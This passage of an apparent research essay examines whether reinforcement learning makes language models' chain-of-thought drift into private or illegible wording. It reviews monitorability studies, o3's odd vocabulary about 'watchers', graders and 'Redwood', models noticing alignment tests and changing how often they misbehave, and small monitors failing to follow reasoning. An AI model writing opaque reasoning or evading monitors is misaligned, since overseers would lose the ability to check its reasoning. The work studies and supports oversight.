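Grok and Gemini are harder to judge. Jose told 1a3orn's readers that Grok 4 writes strange reasoning traces, but nostalgebraist counts Grok among the readable families. Google now shows summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning itself.

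Even where the traces are readable, we usually don't know what the developer did to them. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that a developer applied enough pressure, on purpose or not, to keep a model readable. If reasoning drifts by default, a readable model has probability q. If strange text is an accident, suppose that a readable model has probability 0.9. For five readable families and one strange one, treated as independent, the evidence favors the accident view by a factor of

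(0.9 / q)⁵ × 0.1 / (1 − q).

With q = 0.5, this is about 3.8. With q = 0.8, it is about 0.9, which is almost no evidence. The families also aren't really independent, since developers borrow methods and sometimes train on each other's traces. Several readable models may get their style from one source, which weakens the comparison further.

There are some reasons to think that q isn't very close to 1. The language rewards that DeepSeek and Microsoft AI use don't constrain what words mean. OpenAI's safety training put pressure on o3's reasoning text, and Schoen thinks it made the repetition worse. If other developers used pressure to keep their models' reasoning readable, it must have worked much better than OpenAI's.

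So readable traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi are weak evidence for the accident view. Schoen says that models with unknown training should count as no evidence either way. For that to hold in this calculation, q would have to be 0.9, which is possible but a strong assumption. Anyone who follows Schoen's rule also could not treat a readable trace as independent evidence of hidden pressure.

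The accident view has a similar weakness, because its supporters can blame each model's strange reasoning text on a different training mistake. Schoen objects that this explains each case only after it appears, as with the non-Latin script in a later OpenAI coding model's reasoning.

### What 1a3orn concedes

1a3orn admitted having been wrong to suspect that OpenAI's published examples were extreme selections, perhaps one in a thousand, and agreed that the odd words are very common. "Overshadow" appeared in o3's answers to hard science questions up to about 60,000 times as often as in web text, and "Redwood" appeared in alignment tests as often as about once every 2,900 reasoning tokens. 1a3orn was still reluctant to build a general theory on passages that other people had chosen.

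1a3orn also accepts that strange text can pass from one generation to the next, and expects a new model to write strangely if developers midtrain it on an older model's strange reasoning. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI midtrained its GPT-5 models on o3's traces, in which case odd text in both would count as one piece of evidence rather than two. nostalgebraist suggests that readability can pass on in the same way, and that later Claude models stayed readable partly because they learned from earlier ones.

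Either view therefore allows a large k, the share of drift that a successor inherits in the crude sum for successive generations. The views differ over r, the drift that each new run adds. Suppose k = 0.8. If one bad run adds 1 unit of drift and later runs add none, the next three generations have 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 units. If every run adds 0.2 units, drift rises from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, and keeps rising towards 1.

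### What would show each view wrong

nostalgebraist has made one fairly clear forecast, that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as hard to read as o3. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* describes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "seemingly inventing their own internal language". But Schoen calls Fable's reasoning readable, so the forecast hasn't clearly failed.

A controlled test would be more informative than any single Claude model. Microsoft AI's training would be a good basis for one because its starting data is clean. Researchers could remove the bonus for English, reward only correct answers, and train several copies on problems they can't yet solve. If outside readers misunderstood ordinary words in most of the copies, and did so more often as training continued, the accident view would be wrong. The view would also be harder to defend if drift kept rising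 across generations at developers that start each new model from readable traces.

The drift view would be wrong if the copies learned to solve the new problems while their words kept their usual meanings, however long the training lasted. Model families descended from a model with strange reasoning text would provide another test. If their reasoning became plainer with each generation, even though developers neither filtered the traces nor rewarded readable wording, the new runs would be adding less drift than each reset removes.

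## Does reinforcement learning alone change the language of reasoning?

Reinforcement learning alone can change the language of reasoning, at least in small models. In experiments that control the starting model and the training, outcome-based reinforcement learning sometimes leaves a model's reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning does. But similar training has also made some models more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on monitorability as inconsistent. Much of this seems to come from differences in what researchers measured, which models they started from and how hard the training problems were.

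### Using other models as readers

The most direct test is the October 2026 study by Sullivan and Koller. Nobody can compute drift as they define it, so they test whether other models can follow a reasoning trace. They assume that text further from ordinary language is harder for those models to follow.

The method builds on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). A trained model solves a problem, and the researchers cut its trace at ten points, from nothing to the first 90%. Three small instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, then guess the final answer from each piece without seeing the question. For example, a reader can guess $16 from a trace that lists $12 for notebooks and $4 for pens, before the total appears. The score measures how often the guesses match the trained model's answer, so a clear argument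 for a wrong answer still gets full marks.

The reader models may have drifted too. Sullivan and Koller reply that three different models are unlikely to have drifted in the same way, so their average is a rough stand-in for human language. That is reasonable, but the readers have only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and may fail to follow text that a person would follow easily. The score also depends on structure. Even a trace in plain English will score badly at most cuts if its deciding step comes in the last line.

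### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

Sullivan and Koller used three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They trained each model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with fine-tuning, using five random seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs. A model that is better at mathematics might also write clearer traces, so they also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

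| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Gap with sibling runs as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Gap with sibling runs as readers, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

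The gap adds up the difference in agreement across the ten cuts, measured as an area under a curve. A negative gap means that readers followed the reinforcement-learning traces less well. For Llama and Gemma, the gap is negative in both comparisons, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the negative gap.

The size of the effect is harder to judge because the paper doesn't say how it scales the area. If neighbouring cuts are one unit apart, Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of less than 3 percentage points. If they are a tenth of a unit apart, the gap is about 27 points. But on that second scale, Qwen's +0.56 would require an average gap of 62 points, even though almost nothing about the answer can be inferred from the early cuts. The first scale is therefore more plausible, and most of the difference is probably at the later cuts.

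The study also doesn't report how legible the models were before training. Fine-tuning trained them to imitate solutions written for people to read, so some of the gap may exist because fine-tuning made traces clearer, rather than because reinforcement learning made them less clear.

Sullivan and Koller attribute the pattern to novelty, since Llama and Gemma had much more to learn than Qwen. A chess experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports part of this explanation. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder puzzles, it more often brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened more wrong moves. New wording could plausibly accompany new behaviour, but the chess result is about moves, not language.

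Gemma started with even less skill than Llama, yet its gap was smaller. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely to learn much, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails. If so, drift should be greatest on problems that need something new but that the model sometimes solves, though three models are too few to establish this.

The sample traces are mild compared with o3's. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog, with 30% off for new customers. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning calls the $100 "the total cost of the dog" before correctly giving $70 for the grooming. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. The Gemma model writes that Lily has 50 + 50 = 100 friends, then adds 20 to get the correct total of 120. A monitor that took the label literally would get the number of Lily's friends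 wrong. Fine-tuned models make odd mistakes too, such as "15 - 15 = 5" in one Gemma trace. Sullivan and Koller present these examples as anecdotes.

### Do separate runs drift in the same direction?

Sullivan and Koller tested whether reinforcement learning pushes every run towards the same unusual language by replacing the outside readers with sibling runs, the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. If it does, siblings should understand each other well. Llama and Gemma siblings understood each other less well after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Siblings of Qwen, which showed almost no drift, understood each other better. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, as neutral drift would predict, and that even a model trained on the same data may be an unreliable monitor.

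The evidence for this is weaker than for the basic gap. Fine-tuned siblings all copied the same solutions, which gave them an advantage in reading each other. For both Llama and Gemma, the gap was smaller with sibling readers than with outside ones, as we would expect if the runs had drifted partly in the same direction. But the two sets of readers differ in other ways, so this comparison is also rough.

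The direction matters for successive generations. The crude sum used earlier, in which a successor inherits a share k of the old drift and its own training adds r, assumes that every run drifts the same way. If the directions are unrelated, the distances combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

d² (next generation) = k² · d² (this generation) + r².

Drift in random directions would build up more slowly than drift in a constant direction, although it would be harder to predict. With k = 0.8, it levels off at about 1.7r instead of 5r. With k = 1, it still grows without limit, but it reaches only 2r after four generations instead of 4r.

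### Were the traces doing any work?

A trace might become strange because the model has stopped using it to reach its answer. Sullivan and Koller checked for this in two ways. They first measured how likely a model was to give its final answer after reading only part of its own trace. If the model had settled on the answer at the start, this probability would be high throughout. The probability rose as the trace went on in nearly all runs. The exception was Gemma's fine-tuned checkpoints in the similar-accuracy comparison.

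Replacing each trace with one of similar length from a different problem typically lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.6 to 0.7 in the Llama models trained with reinforcement learning, by about 0.4 in Gemma and by about 0.9 in Qwen. The answers therefore depended on the traces' content, not only on the extra computation from writing more tokens.

This doesn't make the traces logically sound. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small models on artificial mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. Some models learned from normal traces and others from traces with 10% of the text shuffled. On the hardest problems, the models trained on shuffled traces got 60% right and the others 58%, although none of the traces from the shuffled-trace models passed the check. None of the models had reinforcement learning,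 so fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to write traces that help it answer correctly but are unreliable for a reader. A developer who kept every trace with a correct answer would pass these traces on to the next model.

### The same kind of training can improve monitorability

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, got a more encouraging result. They started with Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, both of which had already learned to write long traces. They ran up to 800 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or a mixture. They rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format, and did not score the wording.

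Their main test adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer. A larger model then judges whether the hint influenced the response. For each question the score is

TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁).

TPR is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor flags, adjusted for cases in which the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. TNR₀ is the share of responses that the monitor correctly does not flag when there is no hint, and TNR₁ is the same share when there is a hint but the model does not use it. A monitor that flags 60% of hint-driven answers and wrongly flags 10% of responses in each of the other two cases scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

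The gains came mostly in the first 300 steps:

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures come from the best checkpoint in the period, so random variation probably inflates them a little. The benefit also wasn't universal, as Qwen3-4B became considerably harder to monitor on code questions after training on science.

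Better reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, since monitorability sometimes fell as accuracy rose. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability tended to rise as the models' token choices became more predictable. It also rose as the models paid more attention to the prompt, but fell as they paid more attention to their reasoning when producing the answer. They see a risk that models attending more to the prompt, which contains the hints, may mention hints more often without relying more on their written reasoning.

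As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and tested whether the answer changed too. The results agreed well with the hint test on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

### Different properties, and perhaps different phases

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Sullivan and Koller test whether an outsider can work out where a trace is heading, while Xiong and colleagues mainly test whether a trace reveals one particular influence. A model could use odd labels in its arithmetic and still write plainly that it was going along with the professor.

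The studies also use different baselines. Xiong and colleagues compare a trained model with the same model before training, whereas Sullivan and Koller compare a trained model with a fine-tuned copy. A model's reasoning could become clearer during reinforcement learning and still be less clear than the copy's.

The phase of training probably also matters. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) also finds early improvement, but mainly on problems that the model can learn to solve. On many others, its reasoning stays poor, and it sometimes reaches correct answers by unsound steps. Early training may therefore tidy up reasoning that a model can nearly do already. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitorability levelled off or fell with longer training, but their own runs are too short to show whether drift eventually outweighs the early improvement.

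Both studies find the worst results on hard problems, but they explain them differently. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems, its average monitorability scores were 0.39, 0.36 and 0.21. They suggest that the model rarely solved the hard problems and so had little to learn from. If so, training on hard problems may only have failed to bring the usual improvement. Sullivan and Koller instead attribute drift to learning something new. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by applying both studies' tests to the same checkpoints of a model that does learn to solve hard problems.

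### When the reasoning isn't needed

A third experiment complicates the novelty explanation. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. They compared its reasoning traces before and after training on two measures. Sufficiency is whether another model reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. Causal importance is how much the model's own answer depends on the trace.

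Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance on 19. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. If learning something new were the main cause of unclear reasoning, we would expect the tasks with the largest gains in accuracy to have the worst traces instead.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to do many of these tasks without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, models trained to answer directly scored about 5 points higher on average than models trained to reason first. On the other tasks, models trained to reason first scored 18 points higher. Training doesn't reward a model for keeping reasoning that doesn't improve its answers. In one run described in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the reasoning became incoherent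 partway through training and then disappeared, while the model continued to receive reward.

Reasoning can become less informative because the model no longer needs it, even if no word has changed its meaning. The novelty explanation may still hold for language drift on tasks that do need reasoning, but it doesn't explain every case where traces get worse.

Yu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on even a few examples before reinforcement learning led to much higher sufficiency. They chose eight tasks with very poor traces and first trained the model on explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Without this step, sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during reinforcement learning. With two or eight examples, it ended at around 0.45 to 0.5. With 512, it ended at about 0.75, and accuracy was higher too.

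This is some of the best evidence that the starting point matters, and model-generated data made later reasoning easier to check. However, the researchers asked o3-mini to explain its steps as if teaching a student, so developers who train on a model's raw reasoning may not get the same benefit. Results in chess are again similar. During reinforcement learning in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, models that had first learned to name the best move developed reasoning that didn't match their moves. Models that had first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning did match.

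### Is odd wording a form of compression?

Many developers penalize long traces, so a natural explanation for strange wording is that models are packing more into each token. One informal experiment tested this by comparing the reasoning of Qwen3-4B with that of a version without reasoning training, on the same prompts. It counted how often each token appeared and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

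where p is a token's share of the text. Entropy is higher when a text spreads its use over more tokens, as we would expect if each one carried more information. The reasoning model's entropy was about 0.7 bits lower, which is equivalent to choosing from a vocabulary about 40% smaller.

The lower entropy is weak evidence against compression. The entropy calculation ignores token order, which carries much of a text's meaning. Ordinary answers also contain varied adjectives that add to entropy without adding much information. Reinforcement learning might first remove these adjectives and only later compress the reasoning itself, but the experiment had no checkpoints from partway through training to test that. Reinforcement learning also tends to make models more predictable whether or not it penalizes length, so lower entropy doesn't rule out some compression.

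*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports a more direct test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with the reward

R = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z)),

where z is how many standard deviations an attempt's length is above the average for correct attempts at that problem, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct attempt of average length earns 0.8. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.71.

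The models wrote less but didn't produce degenerate text. They also became more likely to mention a hint that had decided their answer, and shorter traces didn't account for the whole increase. This fits a result from Xiong and colleagues, whose smaller model became easier to monitor when they trained it with a tighter limit on response length.

Training with the penalty made the Qwen model less thorough. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long passage, the original model checked each word and was right 94% of the time. After the training, it was right 84% of the time, partly because it sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once.

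The result is evidence against the idea that any pressure to be brief quickly produces a private shorthand. It is weaker evidence about heavy pressure over a long run, because the main comparisons used about 100 training steps, a KL term held the models near their starting point, and the researchers couldn't shorten the traces much further without hurting performance. They also looked for obvious breakdowns in the text but didn't test whether outside readers could follow it.

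Strange but useful language may also be hard to discover. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a small model rewarded for unreadable reasoning mostly failed to find any that was also useful.

### What follows for frontier models

These experiments were much smaller and narrower than frontier training. Sullivan and Koller used one dataset, and in their reinforcement learning runs they limited responses to 256 tokens and went through the training problems at most twice. Frontier models are far larger, write much longer traces and train on many kinds of task, including some that involve hours of tool use.

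It's unclear whether this gap makes drift more or less likely. A larger model is better at ordinary English and can already do more, which should reduce drift on any given task. But developers train frontier models for longer and on problems that the models can't yet solve, which is where Sullivan and Koller expect drift. A larger model may also be better at finding unusual wording that helps it solve problems.

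Comparisons between existing models don't settle whether reinforcement learning alone changes the language of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that the best-performing models ranked among the least legible to weaker ones, but a weaker model may struggle with a difficult argument even when it is written in good English. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports less legible reasoning on harder questions, but this finding is hard to rely on because a server fault appears to have caused the paper's R1 results.

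Sullivan and Koller claim that limiting drift reduces performance, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't test this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment that is a small counterexample. A reward for accuracy alone made a small model stop reasoning in the intended language altogether, and adding a reward for staying in that language fixed the problem without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without such a reward, also mixed languages in its reasoning. However, bilingual people mix languages too, so switching languages may be a different and easier problem than words changing their meanings.

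I expect long reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks to make frontier models' wording drift somewhat, unless something else keeps it stable. The experiments give little basis for predicting how much, and none of them produced anything like o3's repeated "overshadows" and "illusions". The drift is even harder to predict because frontier training is so varied. Odd wording from one task could spread to others, or ordinary writing elsewhere in the training mixture could limit it.

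## Do the strange passages in released models do any work?

The small models in these experiments mislabelled a few quantities, but a person could still follow most of their arithmetic. Some released models have written passages that nobody can follow. If those passages don't help a model reach its answers, a developer can filter them out before training the next model and lose very little. If they do help, filtering them out could make the next model worse, so the developer has a reason to leave them in.

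### Fourteen models and one judge

The broadest survey is Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. It used GPT-4o to score reasoning traces from 14 models, with higher scores for less readable text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Claude models were clearly easier to read, although Anthropic had applied direct training pressure to the reasoning of some of its models. In the worst traces, random words, nonsensical phrases and non-English characters interrupted the reasoning, but the final answers were coherent.

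We would expect this contrast if training shaped the two kinds of text differently, since developers reward readable answers and mostly ignore how the reasoning reads. But length alone could also produce it. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting at each token. It would appear in about 80% of 8,000-token traces but only about 6% of 300-token answers. Harder questions tend to need longer traces, so length could also explain why Jose found less legible reasoning on harder questions.

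Jose also tested whether the illegible parts of the traces contributed to the answers. Jose cut traces off where their legibility crossed a threshold, gave the model what was left as if it had just written it (a method called prefilling), and had it answer from there. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts were useful.

But cutting a trace short also removes any readable reasoning that comes later. A fairer test would also cut readable traces at the same point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy falls from 60% to 28% when we cut the strange traces, and from 60% to 35% when we cut readable ones of the same length. Then stopping early accounts for 25 of the 32 points lost, and the strange text accounts for at most 7. Without that comparison, the 53% shows that the models hadn't finished reasoning, but not that the strange text was part of the reasoning.

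One reader of the study avoided this problem by giving QwQ complete traces and checking how often it then answered correctly. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after the reader controlled for length. Jose had also sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions to see whether the more legible attempts did better. They did better on some questions and worse on others, with very little correlation overall.

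### What was wrong with R1

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with another hosting company and got far more readable traces and fewer wrong answers. nostalgebraist calls the original gibberish "token soup" because it looks almost as if the server had picked words at random from the model's whole vocabulary. Badly configured servers can produce the same gibberish in R1's final answers. Both hosts seem to have stored the model's weights in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference between their results.

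In the new run, no trace scored above 5 for illegibility. Three scored 5, and the judge cited problems such as repetition and dense chemical notation. In the original data, 60 traces scored 7 or more, and 42 of those led to wrong answers. On the questions where the original traces averaged at least 7, R1 was wrong 78% of the time in the original data and 48% of the time in the new run.

That last comparison probably overstates the improvement. If we pick the questions on which one run did worst, a second run will tend to do better on them by chance. The smaller fall in wrong answers across all the questions doesn't have this problem.

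Jose said it had been a mistake to choose hosts by their labels instead of checking how well each one ran the model, but added that illegible reasoning could be worse than readable reasoning and still better than none. nostalgebraist agreed with this second point, and had not tested whether R1 would have done any worse if it had stopped reasoning when the illegible text began.

The judge may also be unreliable. Jose had heard from others that GPT-4o sometimes gave bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and limits on how well AI judges can detect it. For instance, a judge might mark down a Chinese word that makes sense in context.

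So the R1 scores are weak evidence of how R1 reasons. The QwQ scores may be more reliable, though Jose isn't confident of that. R1-Zero's poor score has some independent support, because DeepSeek reported that the model's reasoning was repetitive and hard to read.

### o3's favourite words

A faulty outside host can't explain the strange text in o3, because Apollo Research studied the model's reasoning in joint work with OpenAI. They compared how often words appeared in it with their frequency in general web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web. OpenAI later used the same comparison to find extreme outliers. The comparison also produced the earlier figure for "overshadow", up to about 60,000 times its usual rate.

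A ratio that large partly reflects how rare the word is in ordinary writing. If a word appears once in every ten million words of web text, 60,000 times that rate is about once in every 170 words, which is still often enough that a reader would notice it on every page.

Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that these words started out at roughly their ordinary rates and became much more common during capabilities training. The earlier figures for "marinade" suggest they were even more common on hard science questions than in tests for scheming. In one chemistry trace that nostalgebraist published, o3 writes "Let's marinade" while working out the shape of a ring of carbon atoms.

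Schoen estimates that the words make sense about a third of the time, meaning that o3 uses them in a sense close to their English one. For example, o3 may write about giving "illusions" of passing a test. As far as he can tell, it never uses the word for something unrelated, such as a truck. He admits that this could be a streetlight effect, in which readers find only the meanings they can recognise. Readers can also see sense in text that has none, so the true share could be higher or lower than a third. Schoen and his colleagues hoped to write a dictionary of o3's terms, but gave up because the meanings changed too much with context.

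A few words seem to be used more consistently. Schoen thinks o3 often uses "Myself" to mean the part of it that reasons, as opposed to the ChatGPT that addresses the user. One trace that OpenAI published includes the phrase "Myself (analysis channel) is internal". nostalgebraist is less sure, because "I" or "we" could replace "Myself" in most of the uses that make sense.

"Redwood" is a better example, because it may have misled expert readers. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, it noted that the model sometimes recognised a test but wrongly attributed it to Redwood Research. OpenAI suggests another reading, because in o3's reasoning "Redwood" seems to refer to almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. Across five tests, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI" did. If GPT-5 uses it the same way, METR may have thought the model was wrong about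 who wrote the test when it had correctly guessed that this was a safety test.

Some of o3's reasoning affects what it does. Schoen reports that when he and his colleagues added or removed statements that o3 was in an alignment test, its rate of misbehaviour changed, though not to 0% or 100%. Those statements were readable, so the result doesn't show whether odd words like "marinade" have any effect. Researchers could use the same method on the odd words, but only if they had access to o3's reasoning. Schoen's team didn't find this vocabulary in OpenAI's large open-weight model, so outside researchers can't use that model as a substitute.

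### Where the loops came from

The released o3 also gets stuck in loops, repeating strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" many times. These loops are the best-known examples of its strange reasoning, and outcome-based reinforcement learning seemed a likely cause.

Schoen later reported that this is mostly wrong. He had examined o3 after its capabilities training but before its safety training. Words like "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common, but the loops were much rarer. OpenAI's safety training included supervised fine-tuning that acted directly on the reasoning text, and Schoen concluded that it was largely responsible for the loops. This surprised him because he had understood from OpenAI's papers and statements that safety training hardly affected legibility.

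His conclusion depends mostly on traces that only he and a few others can access, since OpenAI has released few from before safety training. It also doesn't explain why fine-tuning would cause loops. Fine-tuning may have amplified words that were already unusually common, since the vocabulary itself grew during capabilities training.

If Schoen is right, the loops are poor evidence that rewarding correct answers makes reasoning degenerate, and better evidence that training the reasoning text directly can backfire. But the use of "watchers" and "scoreboard" was already changing before safety training, so outcome-based reinforcement learning is still the most likely cause of that change.

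nostalgebraist accepts that the loops mostly came later, but finds the earlier o3 much harder to read than any other company's models, including R1-Zero. The published traces from before safety training are indeed odd. In one, o3 considers whether anyone will notice that it used code and writes that doing so "is parted of conversation". The general sense is clear enough, but "parted" isn't doing anything that the word does in English.

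A developer that trains a new model on o3's traces would pass on different habits depending on whether it collected them before or after o3's safety training.

### Notation, filler or malfunction

The strange passages could be a private notation, in which words carry information that the model uses later. They could be harmless filler, whose wording doesn't matter. Or they could be a malfunction that uses up tokens and may lead the model to wrong answers.

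Deleting the text is a poor way to tell notation from filler, because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, so even meaningless text could help a little. Schoen mentions research in which models got some benefit from long runs of dots. Replacing the odd words with the same number of random ones would be more informative. Accuracy should fall if the words are notation and stay about the same if they are filler. If the passage is a malfunction, the model should do at least as well when it tries again from just before the trouble started.

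The best evidence for private notation is o3's use of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood". These words appear in sentences, refer to roughly the same kinds of thing from one trace to another, and would be hard to remove without losing part of the argument. Schoen also finds that "disclaim illusions" makes sense more often than "illusions" alone, which might be expected if it were a set phrase.

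On the other hand, o3 is very bad at explaining its own language. In the trace described earlier, where nostalgebraist asked it to think about a string of odd words it often uses, it treated the string as a puzzle, counting letters, taking initials and trying simple ciphers. It never mentioned that it was repeating the same words in its own reasoning. Schoen replies that a model may handle words differently in a prompt than in its own reasoning. That is a fair point, but here the analysis and the repetition were in the same trace. Still, people follow many grammar rules they can't explain, so o3's failure to explain the words doesn't prove that they have no use.

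Another user put some of the odd words into a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 ignored them. When the user tried random words like "glitch" and "quantum" instead, o3 commented on them. This would fit the idea that the odd words are filler. However, someone who repeated the experiment got a less clear result, and both users could see only summaries of o3's reasoning.

The arrangement of the words is also some evidence that they are filler. A reader of the published traces from one test counted 114 uses of "marinade", 100 of them in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A word that nearly always appears in the same phrase can't add much information to it. The reader concluded instead that the words weren't mere padding, because padding wouldn't need a fixed order. But a verbal habit that training had reinforced would explain the fixed order just as well.

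Jose took a similar view when writing about the results, before the problem with R1 came to light. Jose guessed that the strange tokens were leftovers that still helped slightly, perhaps by giving the model more passes to compute in, and expected models to do worse without them, "though not much worse". The 53% fall in accuracy is much larger than that, which is another reason to think that the truncation test mostly measured the loss of later reasoning.

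R1's gibberish is the clearest malfunction, since the model did better without it. Jose also recalled that it became less common at a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. o3's long loops also look like a malfunction. They use many tokens, and o3's reasoning sometimes seems to describe them as a problem. In one case, o3 wrote that it needed to get "marinade" out of its brain.

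Schoen's best guess is that the repetitive text is between pure noise and a complex hidden code, but much closer to noise. I think that is about right for o3's vocabulary as a whole. Most of it is probably filler or malfunction, which a developer could remove from training data without losing much. But a small part seems to carry meaning, often about graders and oversight, the topics most important to understand when monitoring a model.

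### Can weaker models follow the reasoning?

A trace can also be hard to use if it skips steps, even when every word in it is normal. Roytburg and colleagues measured this by testing whether weaker models could use a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, longer and longer openings of each trace and let them generate up to 1,024 tokens of their own before answering.

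Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all of these openings:

U = (1 / |X|) · Σ_x μ(x)

where x is the percentage of the trace that the small models have seen, X is the set of percentages tested, and μ(x) is the share of questions they then get right. Suppose they get 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% right after seeing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the traces. The score is 0.5. If the traces save everything useful for the end, the figures might be 20%, 20%, 20% and 80%, and the score drops to 0.35. A second measure tracks how evenly the useful information is spread through a trace.

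| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
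| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The correlation mentioned earlier, between a model's accuracy and how much its traces help weaker models, is fairly weak at −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last in transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third. The rank correlation across the 12 models in the table is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

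Length matters more. The same kind of comparison gives a correlation of about 0.8 between longer traces and higher transfer utility. This makes sense, since a model that writes out every step gives a weaker reader more to work with. But length doesn't fully explain the ranking. Roytburg and colleagues found that the ranking stayed fairly similar after they adjusted for length (a correlation of 0.73 with the original), and also when they left out openings that already contained the correct answer.

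These results fit the rerun of Jose's test, since R1's reasoning was among the most useful to weaker models. QwQ came fourth, although Jose's judge had given it a fairly poor score. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all 12 models had solved, which leaves out the hardest questions, where Jose found the worst text. They also left out closed models, because the companies that run them release only summaries of the reasoning, so we can't learn from this study how well a weaker model would handle o3's vocabulary.

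The researchers then used small models as monitors to judge whether traces were correct. In some traces, a larger model had planted a wrong answer and carried it through to the conclusion. On competition mathematics, monitors raised fewer false alarms about models whose traces had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.9 for one monitor. In some cases, planted errors were easier to judge than natural ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, a combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 0.83 on planted errors but 0.47 on the model's own mistakes.

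On graduate-level science, the link between transfer utility and better monitoring disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that the small monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts. Without enough chemistry to judge whether a reaction is possible, for example, a monitor can't verify even a plainly written trace about it.

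## What repeated training on model-written text does to its wording

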